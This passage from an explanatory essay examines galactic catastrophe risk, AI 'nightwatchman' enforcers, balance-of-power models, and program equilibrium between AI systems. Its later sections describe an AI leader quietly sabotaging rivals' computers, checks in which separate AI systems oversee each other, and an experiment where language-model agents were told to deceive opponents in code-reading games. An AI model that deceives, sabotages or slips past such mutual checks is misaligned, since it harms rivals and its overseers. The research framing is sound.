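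Stone expects his list to contain fewer than half of the real dangers. That is a reason for caution, but it is hard to write precise prohibitions against risks that nobody can name.

### How small risks add up

If each of N settlements has a chance p of starting a catastrophe at some point, and the settlements are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p equal to one in a million, the results are:

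| Settlements | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | more than 99.99% |

A government on one planet would be happy with a one-in-a-million risk of destroying everything, but if a million governments each carry that risk, at least one is more likely than not to do it. If the risk is per century, the danger also grows with time. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Stone quotes, points out that 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

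The formula is correct, but Stone's conclusion that a catastrophe is practically certain needs two more assumptions. One is that the catastrophe is physically possible. If it isn't, p is zero in every settlement. If there is a 25 per cent chance that physics allows it, the total risk with a million settlements is about 16 per cent, and it cannot exceed 25 per cent however many settlements there are.

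The other assumption is that settlements choose independently. If every settlement ran the same AI with the same goals, they would all make the same choice, and in the extreme case a million settlements would carry the same total risk as one. In a February 2026 follow-up, Stone says that catastrophe becomes inevitable only if those who settle space are powerful, numerous and different from one another. Removing any one of these features removes most of the danger. For instance, people could live in virtual worlds while machines without independent aims gathered resources. Or advanced civilisations might converge on similar moral views, at least on whether to do things that could destroy everyone.

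Stone also considers capping each civilisation's resources below the amount needed to cause a catastrophe. The others could enforce the cap jointly, as the ten communities would, but a few civilisations that found the rule silly could pool their resources to get around it. By this time he put the probability that galactic x-risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the day.

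### Can anyone trigger vacuum decay?

Our vacuum may be only metastable, meaning that the fields that fill space are in a low-energy state but a lower one is possible. If some region reached the lower state, a bubble would spread from it at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it touched. Victims would get almost no warning, because radiation from the bubble would travel only slightly faster than its wall.

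*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 105 researchers, 20 of whom answered. On average, they gave a 45.6 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable. They were then asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger vacuum decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven said there was no chance. Some argued that the hot early universe, or nearly 14 billion years of natural events, would already have triggered it. Five put the chance at 90 per cent or more, on the grounds that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything physics permits.

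The published average for this second question, 18.8 per cent, looks wrong. Five of the 20 answers were at least 90 per cent, one was 50 and one was 10, so the average must be at least 25.5 per cent. An average is also a poor summary of a group in which most people answered either "impossible" or "almost certain". The sample is small, and Stone and colleagues suspect that some respondents gave low numbers because they feared headlines about dangerous colliders.

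Finnveden holds that technology cannot do everything physics permits. Physicists can calculate how a black hole of 10^100 kilograms would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

Damon Binder goes through the physics in much more detail in *Destroying the universe* and arrives at about 25 per cent. The estimate combines two routes:

- The Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, has a 70 per cent chance of being metastable. If it is, there is a 10 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could arrange Higgs particles in the right way, and a 6 per cent chance that it could use tiny black holes instead. This comes to roughly 10 per cent overall.
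- Theories of quantum gravity suggest an 80 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable for other reasons, with a 20 per cent chance that someone could exploit this. That gives 16 per cent.

The chance that at least one route works is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 24 per cent. Binder admits that many of these inputs are guesses, particularly for quantum gravity.

A suitable bubble on the Higgs route would need less than a kilojoule of energy, but the particles would have to form a perfect shell moving inwards, and no known interaction could be used to prepare one. The black-hole route would need an accelerator that, with existing methods, would be nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

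If triggering the decay takes a whole galaxy's resources, then N in the cumulative risk calculation is the number of galaxies that act as a unit, which is far smaller than the number of star systems. Surveillance would also be easier, because a nightwatchman could hardly overlook an accelerator that crosses a large part of the galaxy. The danger would be much worse if someone found a method that needed only a small device and few resources.

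Vacuum decay also might not destroy everything. In Binder's simple model, a bubble can't catch settlers who are already moving away from it at almost the same speed, so some galaxies at the frontier survive. If the settlers move more slowly than the bubbles effectively do, almost nothing survives. The nightwatchman's limits on racing save resources, but they might also slow settlers who would otherwise have escaped.

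### If the universe can't be destroyed

If physicists showed that no catastrophe can spread across a galaxy, the case for near-perfect enforcement would be much weaker. With a million settlements, each facing a one-in-a-million risk, we would expect about one to ruin itself and the rest to carry on. Enforcement by neighbours, treaties about the initial race and strong local defences might then be good enough.

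The argument from suffering would remain, because it does not depend on harm spreading. A cruel or misguided settlement could create suffering on a scale that Forethought puts many orders of magnitude above today's factory farming, for example by running vast numbers of miserable digital minds. Defence dominance would keep rescuers out, so only something already inside the settlement could stop the suffering.

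How much weight this deserves depends more on ethics than on physics. As the number of settlements grows, suffering and happiness both increase, while the proportion of terrible settlements stays the same. Someone who thinks that great happiness elsewhere can outweigh the suffering may accept one terrible settlement in a million, but anyone who believes nothing can compensate its victims will want an enforcer in every settlement.

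*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, agrees that any strategy for space should take such suffering seriously. But it calls Torres's Hobbesian picture of settled space largely flawed and warns that sceptical arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing there. This is a fair worry about a proposal to hold back every fast probe until people agree on a universal code.

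### Locking in the wrong rules

Forethought concedes that installing nightwatchmen everywhere is a lock-in event. Code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress forever, but if it is too narrow or too easy to change, bad actors will find loopholes or rewrite it. No setting avoids both problems, and a mistake in either direction would be copied to every settlement.

Even a rule as simple as "respect property" can decide a great deal, because its effects depend entirely on who owned what when the nightwatchman enforcing it was switched on. Perfect enforcement would make the inequality that *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to much harder to undo, since it would remove the ways unequal societies have sometimes corrected themselves, including revolt.

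The designers of a code can at least avoid tying it to the politics of their time. The proposal for a night watchman on Earth warns against naming the United States and China in the amendment procedure, because both countries may be unimportant in a hundred years. It compares naming them to having an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power today.

Forethought defends the nightwatchman by arguing that the alternatives lock in more. People could fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and give up diversity. Or they could let a wise AI make every important decision and give up freedom. A nightwatchman looks modest beside those two. But settling space more slowly, or settling less of it, is also an alternative, and it keeps more options open, though it leaves most of space unused for longer.

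### One design or many

If every nightwatchman were identical, a single bug could affect all of them, and they would all be stronger than the people they guard. Using different designs would reduce this danger, but each additional design raises the chance that one of them fails and lets a settlement destroy everyone.

The tradeoff is clearer in an example where a million settlements each have a one in a million chance of attempting a universal catastrophe. Each enforcer design in this example has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it useless, and sound designs always work. The settlements could all share a single design, or they could use 100 independent designs that guard 10,000 settlements each.

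| | One design | 100 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one design has a flaw | 1% | 63% |
| Chance that every design has a flaw | 1% | practically zero |
| Average number of settlements with a flawed nightwatchman | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a universal catastrophe | 0.6% | 1.0% |

A single design is slightly safer against universal catastrophes, but variety is much better if the flaw turns the nightwatchman itself into a tyrant. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every settlement has an unbeatable tyrant. With 100 designs, a typical failure affects one settlement in a hundred, and under defence dominance the others may be able to resist. The right number of designs therefore depends on whether one is more worried about settlers causing a universal catastrophe or about nightwatchmen becoming tyrants. If vacuum decay is impossible, the case for many designs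 is strong.

The required reliability is extreme in either case. Forethought asks for "100%", by which it means an expected number of failures far below one across the whole future. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, which is at least 10^15 systems. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each nightwatchman could have at most a 10^-17 chance of failing in its lifetime. If a failure only matters where settlers also attempt a catastrophe, and one settlement in a million does, the limit rises to about 10^-11. Backups and error correction can make random hardware faults very rare, but they do much less against a mistake in the specification, since every backup contains the same mistake.

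### Watching enough, but not too much

The nightwatchman has to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch probes or blind its sensors. Forethought thinks it may need to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system. The nightwatchman could vary how strictly it monitors, so that a few people might evade galactic taxes but nobody could experiment with vacuum decay. Any such surveillance would still make the future worse for some people, because it conflicts with their idea of freedom or privacy.

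The rule against astronomical suffering is the hardest to enforce without intrusive monitoring. A giant accelerator is visible from far away, but a computer full of suffering minds may look like any other computer, which was also Earl's problem with Andy. The nightwatchman would have to audit what computations people run and decide which of them involve feeling. To do that, it would need an answer to a disputed question about consciousness and access to the most private things in a digital society. This rule would still matter if dangerous physics experiments turned out to be impossible, and it expands the enforcer's powers more than any other part of the code.

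Forethought agrees that nobody should trust a present-day government with such powers, because a system for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified tasks. One approach, structured transparency, aims to let an inspector learn only one agreed fact, such as whether a factory is making a forbidden weapon. If strong guarantees of this kind prove impossible, Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal.

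That condition is hard to meet. As Palladium's critique of singletons pointed out, two decades of research have not produced an agent that provably keeps its values. A proof could show that the nightwatchman follows its code, but somebody would still have to translate "property" and "suffering" into mathematical terms. The bans on launching unguarded probes and building giant accelerators seem much easier to specify.

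Dividing the nightwatchman into separate systems could help where proofs aren't available. The proposal for Earth suggests that one system decide what to do, another check whether the decision is within the nightwatchman's powers, and a third act. It also discusses having an American and a Chinese nightwatchman oversee each other, though it doesn't specify who would settle their disagreements. These checks make a fault in one system less dangerous, as long as the others don't share it.

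### One singleton or a million?

Inside a single settlement, the nightwatchman is a supreme enforcer by the tests for a singleton. The inhabitants can't dissolve it even if they all want to.

Between settlements the answer is less obvious. Two copies 50,000 light-years apart can't plan together or come to each other's aid. They have no headquarters that a rebel could capture. In these respects they look like a million separate local governments.

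However, the copies don't need to communicate to act as one. They all follow the same code, so each knows what the others will do. No coalition of settlements could defeat them, since each member would first have to defeat its own nightwatchman. Together the copies decide who may settle which star, and they might collect taxes, so they control the features that Bostrom mentions in his definition. His concept is also broad enough to cover a shared code with no central office.

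The network therefore seems to count as one singleton, at least while its copies stay the same. Forethought accepts most of the first position's claims about stable federations, and proposes making the singleton tolerable by limiting what it does.

Much then depends on who can change the nightwatchmen's code. If a central authority can update all of them, anyone who controls that authority or can forge its messages commands an unbeatable force in every settlement those messages can reach. But the founders' rules stay in force permanently if nobody can update the code.

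Each settlement could instead have the right to refuse updates. The copies would gradually come to enforce different rules, and the singleton would become more like Nozick's geographically distinct minimal states. But a settlement that refused an update against a newly discovered weapon would be the one its neighbours had most reason to fear.

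## Whether a balance of power survives unequal growth

A community can become a danger to its neighbours without breaking any rule, because the compact of the ten communities doesn't limit how fast a member may grow. If one member keeps outgrowing the rest, it will eventually be stronger than all of them together, and the threat of joint resistance will no longer deter it.

### Nine slow communities and one fast one

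Suppose the ten start with one unit of resources each. Nine of them double their resources every 12 months, and the tenth doubles its resources every 9 months. After t years each slow community has 2^t units and the fast one has 2^(4t/3), which is 2^(t/3) times as much. The fast community therefore holds half of everything when

2^(t/3) = 9, or t = 3 × log₂ 9 ≈ 9.5 years.

The problem is easy to overlook for the first few years, because after three years the fast community is only twice as large as each of its neighbours and holds 18 per cent of the total. Its share passes 90 per cent around year 19 and 99 per cent before year 30.

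An economy run by superintelligent machines might grow much faster than any human economy has, so a real federation could have far less time than the example above suggests. If the communities doubled their resources every 12 and 9 days instead of every 12 and 9 months, the fast one would hold half of all resources after 114 days.

### Why a majority breaks the balance

Political scientists have long argued that states can survive without a ruler above them because they combine against any state that threatens the rest. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) models this idea formally. Each state has some resources, and a coalition wins if it has more than half of the total. Leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive, so before they fight or form an alliance, they consider which conflicts would follow.

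This foresight can protect a state that others could defeat. Suppose three states hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of all resources. The second and third could conquer the first and divide its resources so that each ends up with 50 per cent. To prevent this, the first state can give the second 15 of its 40 per cent, which brings the second to 50 without a war. The shares are now 25, 50 and 25, and no state can gain by force. The two smaller states together can't defeat the large one. Neither will help the large state conquer the other, because the large state would then hold more than half of all resources and could conquer its helper next.

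The theory has two definitions of stability because a state can survive but lose a lot, as the first state did. In a later book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a system stable when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. Resource stability requires that the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. That exception is the problem for the ten communities, because the fast community can pass 50 per cent without taking anything from the others.

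A state is safe in this model as long as some winning coalition needs it. Once a single state has a majority, it can win alone and needs nobody. The growth example gets there gradually:

| Year | Fast community's share | Partners it needs for a majority | Slow communities that must unite for a majority without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 18% | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 31% | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 47% | 1 | 9 |
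| 12 | 64% | 0 | Impossible |

By year 9, the fast community needs to win over only one of the nine slow ones to gain a majority, so all nine have to stand together. A slow community that thinks ahead has a good reason to refuse, since it would probably be the next victim. But refusing gains it only about six months, because by then the fast community will have a majority on its own. So it might accept the offer if it trusts a promise of good treatment even slightly.

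The ten communities' plan to resist any attacker jointly is closer to collective security, in which every state helps the victim of an attack. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook ask when collective security and the balance of power can protect every state's sovereignty without outside enforcement of agreements. If the larger side always wins, collective security can't work in the growth example after year 9.5, because the attacker is then stronger than the victim and all its helpers combined.

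### How decisive fighting is

In practice the larger side doesn't always win. A model by the economist Jack Hirshleifer treats the importance of size as something that can vary. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each of them divides its efforts between producing things and fighting over them. If two sides have forces F1 and F2, the first side's share of the disputed resources is

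F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. When m is close to zero, each side gets about half, regardless of the size of its forces. When m is very large, the bigger side takes almost everything, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model.

A simple case shows why stability depends so heavily on m. Suppose both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on forces and fight over everything again each round. If one side is r times as large as the other, it will be r^m times as large after the next round.

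| m | Share won with twice the forces | Size ratio after one, two and three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 |
| 1 | 67% | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 4, 16, 256 |

If m is below 1, an advantage shrinks from round to round until the two sides are nearly equal, but if m is above 1, each victory makes the next one larger, and soon only one side matters.

Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns (m is low enough) and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. If anarchy fails, the result may be a hierarchy or what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds resources for long. Hirshleifer (2009), in a chapter also called *Anarchy and its breakdown*, gives the example of fish in the open sea, which don't try to defend territories because their food moves around so much.

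The ten communities could probably meet the income condition easily, since a small part of a star's energy could keep a community alive. So the main question for them is how large m is, which nobody can measure for weapons that don't exist yet.

A low m also doesn't keep the slow communities from being outgrown. In the simple version, fighting makes the two sides more equal because the weaker side wins back territory in every round. But the fast community can decline to fight and keep growing on unclaimed land.

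Hirshleifer's formula depends on the ratio between the two forces, so the odds stay the same if both grow tenfold. In an earlier note, he described this as one of two basic families of formulas. In the other, success depends on the difference between the forces. Suppose one side's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(F2 − F1)), where F1 is its own force and F2 is its opponent's. Two units against one then win with a probability of 73 per cent, but 20 against 10 are practically certain to win. If war between superintelligences works like this, a balance could fail even if everyone grows at the same rate.

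### How much time a strong defence buys

Defence dominance favours whoever already holds the territory, whereas low decisiveness favours the smaller side. If a unit of force counts D times as much in defence as in attack, and the side with the larger adjusted force wins, then a decisive strategic advantage over the nine slow communities requires D times their combined forces.

| Defender's advantage D | Years until the fast community can defeat all nine together | Its share of all resources by then |
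|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 19.5 | 91% |
| 100 | 29.4 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 39.4 | 99.9% |

If defence is ten times as effective, the fast community must wait about ten years longer before it can conquer the other nine. Unity among the nine matters almost as much, because if they don't help each other, the fast community can start conquering them one at a time 9.5 years sooner. As long as the difference in growth continues, even a very large D only postpones the date when conquest becomes possible.

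Growth around a single star has to stop eventually, though. Forethought estimates that using the solar system's resources could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the ten communities can grow to a billion times their original combined size, they will reach that limit after about 25 years. The fast one will then hold 97 per cent of the total, about 35 times as much as the other nine together and about 315 times as much as each of them.

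The nine are therefore safe from conquest if they support one another and defence is more than 35 times as effective as attack. Without that support, defence must be more than 315 times as effective. Very unequal communities could coexist indefinitely on these terms, so defence dominance is a more useful protection than the table suggests. But the nine would still have lost almost all the resources they might have shared. Forethought warns about this outcome on Earth, where one country or company could use a temporary technological lead to claim unowned space resources and then outgrow the others without military action.

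It is unclear whether defence would have this advantage between neighbours. Over interstellar distances, an attacker has to bring its forces very far, while the defender can use a whole star system's resources. Most of the defender's advantage disappears when both sides orbit the same star. The fast community could also attack its neighbours' computers, or surround the star with so many solar collectors that the others run short of energy. But defenders know their territory and could bury their most important machines deep inside moons. New weapons can also change the balance quickly, as when cannons made many medieval castles much less useful.

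However, the weaker side may be able to deter an attack even if it can't win. By year 25 each slow community holds only about 0.3 per cent of all resources, so the fast community would gain very little by conquering one. If each slow community can destroy more of the fast community's resources than that before it falls, the attacker would lose more than it gained. This deterrence depends on weapons that survive a first strike, and a technically superior opponent might be able to disable them.

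A partial shift towards defence may not be an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. As offence gets stronger, their welfare falls and later rises again, so if offence starts out very strong, a moderate improvement in defence could leave both states worse off. No amount of defence helps against catastrophes that would destroy both attacker and defender.

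### Why the slow communities might strike first

The nine slow communities can foresee what will happen in year 9.5. While they are still stronger, they could attack the fast community and divide its territory. This would violate the compact, since the fast community has broken no rule, but they might do it even if every community knows exactly how strong the others are.

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained this as a commitment problem. A rising power would like to offer a declining one concessions to keep the peace, but it can't commit to honoring them once it has become stronger.

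Suppose a declining side, A, and a rising side, B, dispute resources worth 1 per period. If they fight, the winner takes all the resources forever, and each side loses 0.1 per period to the damage. A's probability of winning is 0.5 now but only 0.2 from the next period on. As before, δ is the discount factor, here A's.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, which is worth

0.4 / (1 − δ).

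Suppose instead that A waits and B concedes everything in the current period, which gives A the full 1. From the next period on, A could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so B has no reason to leave it more than that. Waiting is worth

1 + 0.1δ / (1 − δ).

After multiplying both values by (1 − δ), A prefers war if 0.4 is greater than 1 − 0.9δ, which means

δ > 2/3.

So a sufficiently patient A attacks even though B offers everything it can today. Both sides would do better if A received 0.45 and B received 0.55 in every period. But once B has grown, it can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would no longer accept 0.55.

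The assumption that B would later leave A only 0.1 is harsh. B might instead leave A 0.3, the most it could give up without preferring war. In that case, A attacks only if δ is above 0.86.

Patience helped keep the peace in the repeated game between members of a federation, but here it makes war more likely, because a patient A cares more about its weak position later than about the concessions it receives now. Very patient minds might therefore be good at keeping agreements with equals but unusually dangerous when they are in decline.

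The speed of the decline matters as well. If A's chance of winning falls by d per period, B can compensate it a little at a time, and A attacks at the outset only if

δ > 0.6 / (0.6 + d).

| How the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | d | A attacks if δ is above |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.3 | 0.667 |
| Over 10 periods | 0.03 | 0.952 |
| Over 100 periods | 0.003 | 0.995 |

The growth example somewhat resembles the sudden case, because most of the drop in the slow communities' chance of winning comes after year 6. If Hirshleifer's formula gives the chance of winning and m is 2, the nine slow communities together have a 99 per cent chance at the start and still have 84 per cent after six years. Their chance then falls to 56 per cent in year 9 and 24 per cent in year 12.

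Several things could still prevent the war. If the damage to each side were 0.5 per period or more, A would never attack in this model, because it could expect nothing from a war even now. The nine also have to agree to fight, and each would prefer the others to do it. They may be unsure that the fast community will keep its advantage, in which case waiting could solve the problem without a war. So a rising community may escape attack, but the model shows that a ban on attacks may not be self-enforcing if members have no other way to stop one of them from becoming supreme.

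### Could AI produce a runaway lead?

The growth example simply assumes a difference that lasts for decades. People disagree about whether advanced AI would create one.

The main argument that a balance of power would not survive unequal growth is that AI systems could improve AI, so a small lead could keep growing. Forethought thinks that if software improvements alone quickly make AI much more capable, and continue for long enough, whichever country, company or international project controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government.

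Papazyan (2026) reaches a related conclusion without mentioning superintelligence, using an economic model where lineages accumulate power to win conflicts over resources. In this model, power and resources generally end up in the hands of a few in large societies with unchecked political competition. This supports the worry about inequality more than the prediction of a singleton, because a few powerful communities could still balance one another, though that would probably be little comfort to the communities that had lost their power.

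There are also good reasons to expect several AI powers to last. Each improvement in AI may be harder to find than the last, which would slow the leader and let the others catch up. Training a large model takes months, and chips, factories and power stations can take years to build, so a leader may complete only a few rounds of improvement before its rivals start. Rivals can also ally against the leader, as human players usually do in strategy games when someone gets too far ahead. AI systems could presumably recognise the same danger.

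Companies and empires tend to become less efficient as they grow, partly because the people in them pursue their own interests. This limit on size may be weaker for AI. If copies of one AI avoid conflicts of interest and exchange information almost perfectly, a community run by them could keep the benefits of size for much longer than any human organisation has.

The current race is only weak evidence about whether a lead in AI can last. OpenAI once seemed to be years ahead of everyone else, and now several developers are close together. This suggests that a lead is hard to keep while researchers change jobs, ideas spread and competitors can buy similar hardware. But someone who expects a runaway lead would also predict a close race before one developer pulls away.

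A small gap in time can also turn into a large gap in ability. If a developer is three months ahead and everyone follows the same path, its advantage depends on how fast ability doubles at that point:

| Time for ability to double | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

The race looks equally close in all four cases when measured in months. So today's gaps don't show how large the gaps would be if progress became much faster, and they are even less informative about communities that have lived apart for centuries.

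If ability later levels off, the others catch up, so the leader has to use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage. Three months is probably too short to win elections or buy up most of the economy, but it could be long enough to break into rivals' computers and quietly sabotage their work. A leader might also stop the others from launching space probes. It would then get most of the resources in space even if its rivals survived on Earth, though it might have to maintain the blockade for thousands of years or more.

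A leader seems more likely to make its lead permanent by interfering with everyone else than through faster growth alone. That is somewhat encouraging for the ten communities, since a compact can forbid sabotage and blockades, and victims have a strong reason to look for them. But the rules would have to be in force before anyone has the advantage.

### Sharing, capping and inspecting

A joint patrol wouldn't solve the problem of unequal growth, even if it grew along with its members. Suppose every community hands over a fifth of its resources to the patrol. The fast community can then defeat the patrol and the other nine once it owns more than 62.5 per cent of everything, which happens after 11.7 years, compared with 9.5 without a patrol. To prevent this at any level of inequality, the patrol would have to control at least half of all resources, and it could then defeat all the members together.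 So if the federation wants to avoid a supreme patrol, it has to address unequal growth itself.

The simplest remedy is to share the technology behind the faster growth. If the nine receive it after six years, the fast community is by then four times as large as each of them, and its share of the total stays at 31 per cent. Sharing also avoids the commitment problem. A promise to pay the nine every year would depend on the goodwill of a community that is becoming stronger, but that community can't take back knowledge it has already shared.

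The fast community has some reason to agree to share its technology, since it might otherwise be attacked while it is still weak. That reason weakens as it approaches a majority, so the other nine should ask early. But sharing could spread knowledge of dangerous weapons, and it doesn't help if the fast community is growing faster for a reason other than technology, such as a greater willingness to save and invest.

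Another remedy is to cap growth. Forethought suggests that the United States could pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year, in the hope that China would do the same. Countries could also limit chip production, or agree not to seize unclaimed resources in space for now. The agreement on space would have by far the largest effect, because it would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion.

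Forethought is fairly optimistic about such agreements because leaders who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on a new world order, and most would probably prefer slower change if their rivals slowed down too. It also favours laws and institutions that expire unless renewed, and cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. A cap on growth could begin the same way, although a community that expects to be stronger when the cap expires might use the renewal to demand better terms.

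Some ways of slowing AI conflict with the balance of power. Forethought notes that a country with a large lead could pause at dangerous moments, whereas one with a rival close behind might not dare to. But a large lead also makes a decisive strategic advantage possible. Forethought therefore prefers plans that divide power within the leading country, share the lead among a coalition of democracies, or give AI development to a fully global project.

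A cap on growth also requires inspection. Suppose all ten communities agree to double their resources no faster than every 12 months, but one puts 1 per cent of its resources into a secret site that grows faster. The time until the cheater is as large as the other nine together is as follows:

| Time for the secret site to double | Time until the cheater holds half of everything |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 29 years |
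| 1 month | 10.5 months |
| 1 week | 10 weeks |

Inspecting each moon once every few years would probably be enough to catch the slowest-growing of these sites. Inspectors could also look for physical evidence, because a site many times the size of its owner's legal economy has to get energy from somewhere and give off heat. A site that doubles every week leaves much less time to find it, persuade the other members and organise a response. A federation may therefore need to limit the technologies that allow very fast growth as well as the growth itself.

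Software is harder to inspect than power stations, partly because an improved program can run on the same computers as the old one without using more energy. Forethought doubts that governments could easily enforce laws against rapid software improvement, but it thinks a country that started to accelerate would find it very hard to hide this from its rivals, because they are so good at spying. That may be true of the United States and China, but the ten communities might have much better ways of hiding such progress.

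Inspection helps only while the other communities can act on what inspectors find. If inspectors discover in year 3 that one community is breaking the cap, the other nine are still much stronger and can force it to stop. By year 12 they could no longer do so, even if the report were just as accurate. Unless defence is much easier than attack, either the nine have to act while they are still stronger, or the fast-growing community has to be able to make a promise that will still bind it when nobody can punish it for cheating.

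## Whether advanced AI can make promises binding

A treaty records what a government has agreed to, but it can't show what that government will do once it is stronger. That is why the nine slow communities might attack the fast one early. AI systems could be different because they consist of code, which others might read, test, copy or help to write. If the fast community could prove that its AI will keep the compact after outgrowing everyone else, the ten might not need an outside enforcer.

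The proof wouldn't have to be perfect. In the example of a declining and a rising power, the declining side can expect 0.4 per period if it attacks now, but only 0.1 per period later if it waits and the rising side takes all it can. Suppose the rising side promises to leave it 0.45 in every period. A very patient declining side should wait if the chance that the promise is genuine is at least

(0.4 − 0.1) / (0.45 − 0.1) ≈ 86 per cent.

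If the rising side promises 0.6, the most it could give up without preferring war, 60 per cent is enough.

Communities could try to earn this much trust by letting others read their programs, building institutions whose goals never change, or handing power to an agent they all build together.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the others as text before it acts. In the one-year version of the compact game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, two communities could both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, keep the compact. Otherwise, break it."

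If both communities submit this program, both keep the compact and get 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program breaches the compact, and the community that switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the pair of programs a program equilibrium. This equilibrium lets two communities cooperate even if they meet only once and have no reputation to lose.

With more players, each program also contains a punishment for every possible violator. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Once the fast community can defeat the other nine, no punishment in their programs would hurt it, so it would have to commit before then.

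The original program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies stop cooperating if someone adds a comment to one of them, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Ten communities that wrote their software separately could not expect their programs to match exactly. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

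Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem resolves this:

1. If there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, the first cooperates, and the same holds the other way round.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
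3. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The two FairBots can use different programming languages and even somewhat different systems of logic. If their logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit them. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that always cooperates. An unconditionally peaceful community would therefore be safe among FairBots, but PrudentBots would exploit it.

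The original FairBot can search for proofs without limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that two such programs still cooperate if they can only search for proofs up to a certain length, as long as that limit is large enough. Of the roughly 100 computer science students and faculty the researchers asked, around 95 per cent guessed that the programs would defect.

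A program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect seems nicer than FairBot but does worse. Two copies of it defect against each other, for the same logical reason that two FairBots cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that in their formal system the FairBot type also exploits this trusting type. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions should consider using FairBot's more demanding rule before they open themselves to inspection.

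Programs can also predict each other by simulation, the method Oesterheld (2018) used in *Robust program equilibrium*. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program using this method responds identically to any two programs that behave the same. But two programs that simulate each other would run forever, because each simulation would start another. A program can break the loop by skipping the simulation and cooperating one time in a hundred, so that the chain ends after about 100 steps on average.

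### What language models do in these games

Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that proving facts about toy programs is much easier than proving them about a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) therefore replaces proofs with language models that act as "approximate interpreters" of each other's strategies. How well this works depends on how well the models interpret code.

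Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced the programs' telltale names, and 84.2 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. As a group, the models were less accurate on programs that act partly at random.

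In a second experiment, agents built on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played against each other. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair of agents wrote programs over ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one, and the programs could also read each other during play.

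The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. However, every type scored best against the cooperative agents, which suggests some exploitation. The researchers then simulated populations in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations made up entirely of cooperative agents or entirely of deceptive agents were stable. In a more complicated game, in which agents collect coins on a grid, the plain score maximisers replaced all the other types.

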